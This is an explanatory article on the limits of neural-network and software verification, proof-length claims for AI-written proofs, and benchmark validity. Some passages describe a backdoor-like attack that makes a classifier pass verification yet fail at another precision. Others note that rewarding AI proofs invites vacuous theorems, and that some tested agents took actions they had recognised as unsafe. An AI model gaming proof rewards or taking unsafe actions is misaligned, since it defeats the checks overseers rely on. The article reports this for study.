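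A bug can also make a verifier seem to improve if you count only the programs it declares safe. Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, ran its yearly versions on a set of neural-network programs with known answers. The number of programs that ESBMC declared safe jumped around 2022 and 2023, but many of those verdicts were wrong because one algorithm had been implemented incorrectly. Nobody noticed the bug until an earlier version of the test set came out, after which incorrect verdicts fell from 295 to zero.

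### A network that passes verification and fails in use

A verifier without bugs can still prove something about a different network from the one deployed. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits.

Rounding can break properties that obviously hold in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, a nonlinear step that some networks use in place of ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. But Manino and colleagues give an example where, in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

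The order of the calculation also affects the result. Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and the standard file format for networks does not specify the order.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, three researchers from the University of Szeged took an MNIST digit classifier that had been trained to resist small changes to the input images. They added a few neurons whose output depended on how the computer rounded, and used them to switch the classifier's behaviour. With the same weights, one altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

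Researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, part of the method behind the competition winner. Each verifier received a network that misbehaved at a numerical precision other than the one the verifier used, and all ten configurations failed to detect the problem reliably. In a variant triggered by the order of addition, accuracy on the same graphics card rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the card processed ten images at a time instead of one. The verifiers detected that variant but all missed a harder one.

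This attack requires altering the weights before verification, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks fail so badly. Manino and colleagues studied ordinary networks from a competition, translating them into C and rechecking 208 properties with known counterexamples. For two properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. Accidental differences therefore seem uncommon, but the researchers could not check in the same way whether any proved property had become false.

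### The 2026 rule on near misses

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only if a small numerical tolerance was allowed. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample that violated only the relaxed version of it.

Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the stated set. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software, on an ordinary processor, and check the output against the original property. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

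For example, suppose a counterexample must produce an output of at least 1, and the reference run gives 0.99995. The tool that found the counterexample earns 10 points, and so does a tool that reported the property as proved, so contradictory answers can both count as solved. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that some borderline cases would give different results on another system. Because the rule changed, recorded error counts are not directly comparable with those from earlier years.

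### Compression and other chips

Developers often compress a network by storing its numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and time. Some chips use 16-bit or 8-bit formats for the same reason. BFloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two to three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format keeps about seven. The compressed network is a different function, so the original certificate does not automatically apply to it.

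A certificate can still hold after compression if someone proves a limit on how much the outputs change. Measuring the change on a thousand test images would not prove such a limit. In the earlier Lipschitz example, scores of 3.0 and 1.6 gave a certified radius of 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. Suppose compression changes each score by at most 0.1 for every input in the region. The top score can fall by 0.1 and the runner-up can rise by 0.1, so the margin shrinks from 1.4 to 1.2 and the radius to about 0.85.

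Moving the same 32-bit network to another chip usually changes the scores much less, but the same argument applies. The Szeged researchers proved that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the deployment's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies between runs, this guarantee no longer holds. Verifying the network in higher precision doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds.

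A company that wants such a guarantee must therefore keep its software and hardware settings fixed, which may reduce speed, and run a new check after changing any of them. The researchers mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as another promising approach because its rounding errors are easier to bound.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can write out its proof so that a smaller, independent program can check it. For the two-neuron network in the earlier example, proving that y never exceeds 2 takes only three cases: x₁ + x₂ negative, x₁ + x₂ positive with x₁ − x₂ negative, and both positive. The proof file would list these cases and why the limit holds in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover all inputs and repeat a few additions. It would not need the verifier's code for choosing splits or running on a graphics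 card, which could contain many bugs.

The main drawback of having the verifier produce a proof for a checker is the proof's size, because it has to record every case, and larger networks can need millions. Ladner and colleagues cite several research projects on such proofs but describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal.

SV-COMP, the competition for ordinary software verifiers, already penalises answers without valid supporting evidence. But Manino and colleagues point out that it checks this evidence with other specialised verifiers, which can also be wrong. They relied on known answers instead. A checker adds most confidence when it is simple enough for people to inspect or prove correct. Even then, a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounding that occurs when the system runs on a computer.

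### Verified certifiers and floating-point code

Another remedy is to prove the certifying program itself correct. This is most practical for Lipschitz certificates, because the program is short. The Lipschitz constant L needs particular care, because a common method for calculating how far a matrix can stretch distances approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L comes out too small and the certified radius too large. A proof of the program would have to rule this out. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates of this kind and cites an earlier certifier with a formal proof. The drawback is that these certificates are useful mainly for networks designed to keep L small.

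The most direct approach is to verify the code that will actually run, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes per problem. On average, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of the problems and a wrong answer on 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

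CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, all of them SAT ReLU networks. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks.

The figure of 170,000 parameters is the size of the largest network in the test set, a SAT ReLU network with 144 variables, which no one verified. In that family, ESBMC solved only problems with five or eight variables. By the researchers' formula, those networks have at most about 700 parameters.

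## Lines of proof and numbers of verified programs

The software verifiers in those experiments had to find a proof by themselves within 15 minutes. With a proof assistant, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check is valid even if nobody reads the proof, so the proof can be very long. Now that AI models write proofs, proof length has started to appear in headlines.

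The 180 million lines in Smith's headline come from proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic published the proofs in October 2026 with Theorem, a formal verification company.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points, which are short functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. For example, cJSON is a small library that reads and writes JSON, a common text format for data. Its entry point in Debian's *cjson_read_fuzzer.c* takes the bytes and their number, parses the bytes as JSON, writes the result back out as text and frees the memory.

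A fuzz test checks one input at a time. *Pre-QED*, a follow-up paper from November 2026, describes how the project turned such tests into theorems, and the steps in *Pre-QED* (2026) are roughly these:

1. A compiler combines the library and its entry point into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors.
2. The compiler also inserts two sets of checks, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. They stop the program when it touches memory that it should not, or does something for which the C language defines no result.
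3. A specification requires the program to exit normally on every allowed input.
4. Claude writes a proof of the specification in the proof assistant Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

The resulting theorem has the same form as the robustness property of the digit classifier:

> for every byte string d under 64 MB, running the program on d in the machine model ends in a normal exit.

The number of such byte strings has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and rule out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that the programmers wrote into the code). The proofs model a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with simulated Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory.

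The theorem's meaning depends on the inserted checks. A C program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer often keeps running normally, and the error may leave an opening for an attacker. Without the checks, such a run could exit normally and satisfy the theorem. The checks make the program stop with an error instead, so the proof rules the run out. "No memory-safety error" therefore means no error that the checks can detect. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone, and it can miss a bad access that jumps over the zone into another valid block.

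### 391 lines of C and 630,000 lines of proof

In the cJSON example, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 per line of code. Most of that length comes from the proof's level of detail.

To execute the C statement "count = count + 1", the processor loads a value from memory, adds one and stores the result. The inserted checks add instructions that test whether the address is valid and whether the addition overflows. A proof about the compiled program has to cover all of these instructions. It must establish which address the processor is using, that the program may use it, that the count is not already at its maximum, and that nothing else in memory has changed. If the statement is inside a loop, all of this must hold on every pass, however long the input is.

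The compiled program also contains a lot of code that cJSON's developers didn't write, such as the routines that allocate memory. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a more natural ratio of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

A longer proof does not necessarily prove more. For any whole number n, n² + n is even, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. This one-line proof covers every n. Checking each n from 1 to 1,000 separately would take a thousand lines and cover only those cases.

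In 2009, the developers of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), completed a machine-checked proof of about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes the result as functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. A kernel that never crashed but let one program read another's memory would satisfy a no-crash theorem but not this one. The cJSON proof therefore used about 70 times as many lines per line of code to establish a weaker property.

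Part of the extra length provides a stronger guarantee. The original seL4 proof was about the C code and assumed the compiler was correct, while a proof about the compiled program still holds if the compiler has a bug. People also wrote the seL4 proof by hand, over years, so they had good reason to keep it short.

A third project falls between these two. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the reference software for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports roughly 6.5 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read earlier messages.

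| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 | does exactly what its specification requires |
| cJSON example | 391 lines of C | about 630,000 | no crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Signal test program | compiled program that uses Signal's library | about 6.5 million | secrecy and authenticity of messages |
| All OSS-Fuzz proofs | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | about 180 million | no crash on inputs under 64 MB |

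Even the counts are uncertain. The description attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the paper gives 6.5 million. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits Claude with a billion lines of Rocq for the work that Smith put at 180 million. Such gaps could arise from counting automatically generated text, or drafts that the final proof doesn't use. A figure that can differ by a factor of two or five while the theorems stay the same can't measure what the theorems guarantee.

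### Hundreds of bugs

The OSS-Fuzz work is still a large advance. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes, whereas seL4, a single program, took experts years. While trying to write the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs in libraries that Google had already fuzzed. *Pre-QED* mentions some that appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because large inputs are slow to run. Another, according to OpenNET, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

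Outsiders can check these bugs more easily than any other part of the result. Anyone with the right build can run the program on the input that triggers the bug and watch it fail. Keles says he therefore trusts a bug report more readily than an announcement that someone has verified a system.

The researchers also planted seven bugs. Random testing missed five of them and the proof missed none. A sound proof can't miss a bug that violates its theorem, so the experiment mainly checked what the proof relies on, such as the specification and the machine model. If the specification had been too weak, or the model had failed to track crashes, Claude might have "proved" a program with a planted bug. Catching all seven is good evidence against a gross mistake of that sort, but weaker evidence about kinds of bugs that nobody planted.

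Two smaller results from the same project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. No proof could show that this description matches CPython, the standard version of the language, so the researchers compared the two on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs where they differed, all known edge cases.

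### Where the no-crash guarantee stops

The proofs cover RISC-V programs with the C library musl built in. Anthropic acknowledges that most people instead run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and "dynamically link them against glibc" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Glibc is the usual C library on Linux, and dynamic linking means that the program loads it from a separate file when it starts. According to OpenNET, the proofs also leave out threads and faults in real hardware.

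The theorem also covers only one way of using each library. *Pre-QED* shows that a proof derived from a fuzz test can hold while the library remains buggy. Suppose an entry point always calls a library's "open" function before its "read" function. A proof for that entry point gives no protection to an application that calls "read" twice after closing the file. For cJSON, the fuzz test includes only the main part of the library, so the theorem can't cover the functions in a second file, cJSON_Utils. To get closer to a guarantee for whole libraries, *Pre-QED* introduces an automatic way to generate broader test programs for verification and provides them for 29 libraries.

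This also makes 239 hard to interpret. Splitting one entry point into three narrower ones would add two to the count without proving anything new. The published materials include specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so 239 counts only successes. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts.

Whether a program crashes can depend on how it was built. In July 2026, a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) carried a write-up of unfixed bugs in cJSON. A few of the crashes appear only when AddressSanitizer and a second set of checks are both active and the compiler's optimisation is off, because the checks make the program use more of its limited stack memory. With AddressSanitizer alone, or with optimisation on, some of the same inputs produce an empty result instead. A proof that one build doesn't crash therefore doesn't automatically apply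 to another, even on the same processor.

The guarantee also depends on which version of a library someone uses. Claude patched the bugs it found, and a no-crash theorem can be true only of code without such bugs. For those libraries, the proof covers the patched version, so users who haven't installed the patch don't have the guarantee. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes.

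An October 2026 proof by Zellic, a security company, covers a program for the more common processor, 64-bit x86, with glibc built in. It covers everything the program does from when Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Even simple programs are harder to verify in this setting, because glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text, in the version selected for Zellic's processor, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. Both routines do the same job, but a proof about the glibc routine will be much longer.

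Zellic's theorem assumes the exact processor model of the company's test machine and a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory. It requires every run that reaches the programmer's code to end in a specified way, but allows the program to crash during start-up. That requirement alone would not rule out a program that crashed at start-up every time. Leip presents the release as a research preview and states these conditions openly, so readers can judge whether they matter.

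### How a checked proof can establish very little

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted. For the OSS-Fuzz theorems, this includes the models of the RISC-V processor and Linux, Rocq's kernel, and the specification. Because the theorems are about the compiled program, most of the compiler is outside the trusted base. However, concluding that the library has no memory errors also requires trusting the part of the compiler that inserts the memory checks.

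Tolmach and Klaus wrote their article for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and therefore benefits if customers think AI-written proofs need expert review. But their central argument is easy to confirm without trusting them. The kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it can't check whether the definitions match the real program or whether the theorem is what anyone wanted.

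A count of verified programs can mislead most simply by including programs with weak specifications. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a function for sorting a list of numbers must return its output in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The proof is short and correct, but the function is useless. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

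An extra assumption can do even more damage, because anything follows from an assumption that is never true. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from the benchmark FaithformBench, AI translators were given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. One translator turned the claim into a Lean theorem in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A developer who rewards an AI model for every finished proof encourages it to produce theorems like this one.

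The third problem is that the model may differ from the real system. In another benchmark, SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the etcd database keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original academic paper on the method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code. A valid proof based on a wrong description may not apply to the software that people run. The OSS-Fuzz project avoided this risk for the program itself by working directly on the compiled file, although people still had to model the processor and Linux correctly.

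Verified systems have had problems caused by more ordinary gaps. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, the same general idea as Lagrange Labs' proofs of AI inference. In October 2025, its maker announced an effort to formally verify "the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips", meaning the system's main components. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the effort had established strong security properties for certain parts. This result is useful but much narrower than many readers of the announcement would have assumed.

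For this reason, Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the properties they verified. He points out that even seL4 and CompCert, a verified C compiler, had bugs after extensive peer review. In his view, AI has led to far more verified software than the old habits of review can handle. He also credits Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their limits and trusted bases.

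DeepMind's Signal paper gives a more useful line count. Besides the 6.5 million lines of proof, Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. At 50 lines a page, that is about 500 pages. Reading them would be hard work but feasible for a team of reviewers, and nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof. A small trusted base is generally better, unless it is small because the specification requires very little.

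The Signal team also tested its specifications by putting two historical bugs back into copies of the program. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that, for each bug, the team proved that the altered program violated a security theorem. An empty specification would have failed this test. The report adds that the proofs cover only a small command-line program for one-to-one conversations, exclude key generation and assume that the underlying cryptography is secure.

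### Verified code and the behaviour of a model

All of these proofs concern ordinary software, which follows rules that programmers wrote. None of them limits what a language model will write. Even if Claude proved that the software running a chatbot never crashes, the chatbot could still give dangerous advice.

Proofs about ordinary code can nevertheless make an AI system safer. An AI agent acts through software that carries out its commands, and that software can refuse some of them. A developer could try to prove a theorem such as this:

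> for every text t that the model produces, the program deletes no file outside the project folder.

The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary text, so it holds for a model of any size, including one trained to cause damage. It doesn't require understanding the model's weights. But it covers only the deletion of files. The agent could still write harmful code inside the folder, or send private data over the internet if the software allows it.

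Tolmach and Klaus describe a recent use of formal methods on this kind of software. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal descriptions of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs, including some that depend on the timing of events. The fixes make the toolkit more dependable, but they do not change what an agent built with it decides to do.

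A theorem about the model's own behaviour would be something like "the chatbot never gives useful help with making a weapon". Proving it would require a definition of "useful help" precise enough for a computer to check, and nobody has one. Existing proofs about language models, such as those for GPT-2, concern small changes to the numbers inside the network. A count of verified programs, however large, is evidence about a different part of the system.

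### AWS's 99%

AWS advertises its Automated Reasoning checks tool with "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". The tool uses formal logic to check a chatbot's answers. A customer supplies a document of rules, which the tool turns into logical formulas. A language model later translates each of the chatbot's answers into the same notation, and a program called a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

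The solver's part is exact, but both translations from plain language can go wrong. Suppose a company's policy is that employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service, which might be translated as "eligible if months of service ≥ 12". An employee writes that she joined a year ago and spent two of those months on unpaid leave, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. The solver proves this answer right if the translation records 12 months of service, and wrong if it records 10. Both proofs are valid, and which one applies depends on whether the company counts unpaid leave as service, which the policy may not specify.

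The "mathematical guarantees" in AWS's announcement can therefore apply only to the step after the translation. If the translation is right 99 times in 100, the final verdict will be right about 99 times in 100, however exact the solver is. Research suggests that translation errors are easy to overlook, because a formula can pass every automatic check and still mean something different from the sentence it came from. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which an AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. Company policies are simpler than graduate mathematics, so AWS's tool may do much better.

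The 99% could also mean at least two things. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One tool might approve 891 of the right answers, which is 99% of them, but also approve 30 of the wrong ones. Another might approve only 100 answers, 99 of them right, so that 99% of its approvals are right but it fails to approve 801 right answers. A bank that fears giving customers false information would prefer the second tool, and a shop that wants quick replies might prefer the first.

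"Up to" suggests that 99% was the best of several results, perhaps for one kind of document or one setting of the tool. A customer can get a more relevant figure by having staff label several hundred of the chatbot's answers about the company's own rules, including many wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong answers the tool approves.

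## Benchmark coverage and numbers of tests

Several hundred labelled answers would give that customer a useful estimate, but only for questions like the ones the staff chose. Tests of a language model always leave most inputs untried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, inputs of exactly 20 tokens. A computer trying a billion of them every second since the universe began would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶.

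*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input in a set before it can prove anything about all of them. "Full coverage" of a language model therefore has to mean full coverage of a list that a person wrote, and tests can reach 100% coverage even if that list is bad.

### What goes on the list

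For ordinary software, the list used to measure coverage usually contains the program's lines of code or its branches, the points where it can take different paths. Lines are of little use for a neural network because its code mostly multiplies and adds, and almost any input runs all of it. Researchers have counted neurons instead. Safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, use lists of hazard categories (such as self-harm or violent extremism), languages and attack types (such as jailbreaks or hidden instructions).

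A small number of tests can cover every item on several separate lists. If a benchmark has 12 hazard categories, 10 languages and 5 attack types, twelve well-chosen prompts can include each of these at least once, which would support a claim of 100% coverage on all three lists. But the items can be combined in 600 ways, and twelve prompts test only 2% of those combinations.

### Code coverage and faults found

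A software function that divides a total by a count can reach 100% line coverage with a single test, such as dividing 10 by 2, because that test runs every line. The function still fails when the count is zero.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults. They used five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. A tool produced thousands of faulty copies of each program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. They drew random sets from the tests that each program's developers had written: 1,000 sets of 3 tests, 1,000 sets of 10, and so on, for a total of 31,000 sets. They then measured each set's coverage and the share of faulty copies it detected.

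Across test sets of all sizes, coverage and fault detection rose together, with rank correlations from 0.79 to 0.95 (1 means both put the sets in the same order). But a larger set tends to have more coverage and find more faults because it contains more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of equal size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

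Stricter kinds of coverage gave much the same results. The strictest kind the two researchers tried requires a test for every combination of conditions in a decision, so a decision with five conditions needs 32 tests. The aviation standard DO-178B requires something similar for the most critical aircraft software, and the researchers suggest that the requirement may add cost without necessarily improving quality.

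Their evidence on that last point is limited, because their random sets rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relationship only at very high coverage. They also treated every faulty copy that the full set of tests missed as harmless, which removed up to 35% of the copies for one program. More tests did find more faults, which is encouraging for people who count tests, but developers had written these tests to check different things. Holmes later co-wrote a comparison of coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a way to assess how well a list of test goals represents a given fault. Testers could use it to decide whether to trust a list before they report what share of it their tests covered.

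### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three digit classifiers. It seemed reasonable to look for hidden faults with inputs that activated the remaining neurons.

The choice of activation threshold alone can greatly change a neuron coverage figure. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same activations count as 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

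Even full neuron coverage can leave most of a network's behaviour untested. In the earlier two-neuron example, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 makes both ReLU outputs positive. If a neuron counts as covered whenever its output is positive, this single test covers 100% of the neurons. But the network follows a different formula for each of the four combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the test checks only one of them.

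Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage is a good target by adding a reward for activating more neurons to two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image until the network gets it wrong. They generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks. Six classify digits or small pictures, and two steer a car. They then checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better on three measures, with 64 results for each.

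| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Predictions spread more evenly over the possible answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A tester who tried to increase neuron coverage would often have generated stranger images that exposed fewer failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and did not establish a cause. They warn against using neuron coverage as the goal when generating tests, but they don't conclude that the measure is useless.

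*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which models were retrained with coverage-driven tests. Coverage rose, but the quality of the retrained models did not improve accordingly.

The most recent evidence concerns language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five transformer models. Inputs that made a model fail added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so the measures responded mostly to novelty and barely to whether an input caused a failure. They were better at detecting variety, correctly tracking how widely a set of inputs was spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly it covered the categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide the search for failures produced 3.35% or 4.56% more of them (the paper gives both figures).

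### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A hazard category is less precisely defined than a line of code or a neuron. A prompt counts towards "harassment" because someone labelled it that way, whether or not it resembles the harassment people experience. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is named after.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts choose from the remaining papers and assess the ones they chose. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the others covered subjects such as reasoning and programming.

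Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Two experts assessing the same paper agreed moderately, so different reviewers could have produced somewhat different percentages.

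A small, well-chosen set of questions can be more valid than a large one. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Adding a thousand more AIME questions would not fix this. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data, and only 17.1% used any random sampling.

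Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks devoted to safety. They sorted them by whether people already knew about the risk and understood it:

| What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with prompts fixed in advance | 170 |
| New forms of known risks | 33 |
| Documented machine-learning problems that safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
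| Risks nobody had anticipated | 2 |

A developer who adds ten more benchmarks is therefore likely to add mostly fixed prompts about familiar risks. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels. In most of the benchmarks without levels, a rude joke and a usable recipe for a poison could each count as one failure.

### Safety scores that follow capability

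Psychologists test construct validity partly by comparing scores across tests. A test should agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. For safety benchmarks, the obvious comparison for discriminant validity is general capability, because a score that rises whenever a model gets larger provides little information about safety work.

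Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for dozens of models. For chat models, the procedure was as follows:

1. Collect the scores of 26 models on a range of capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Find the single weighted combination of these scores that varies most between the models. It accounted for about 71% of all the variation and served as each model's capability score.
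3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
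|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

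Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely followed the models' general capability. A developer can raise these scores by training a bigger model, and could then present the gain as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

A high correlation undermines the claim that safety research produced the gain, or that overall risk fell. The score can still be accurate, and a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But a larger model would probably also know more about biological weapons, so a report that included TruthfulQA and left out WMDP would be one-sided. A low correlation proves little by itself, since random scores would also have one.

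Sometimes the scoring rule, not the set of questions, creates the link to capability. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. Suppose model A always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and in a simplified version with only right and wrong answers its Brier score is

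> 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Model B assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is only 0.05 because it is rarely wrong. In Ren, Basart and colleagues' data on chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Four agent benchmarks and 18 models

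*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 newer benchmarks that test AI agents and concluded that they cover a broad range of risks but use immature methods. In several of them, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so testing whether an agent recognises unsafe actions cannot replace testing whether it takes them.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies):

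> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

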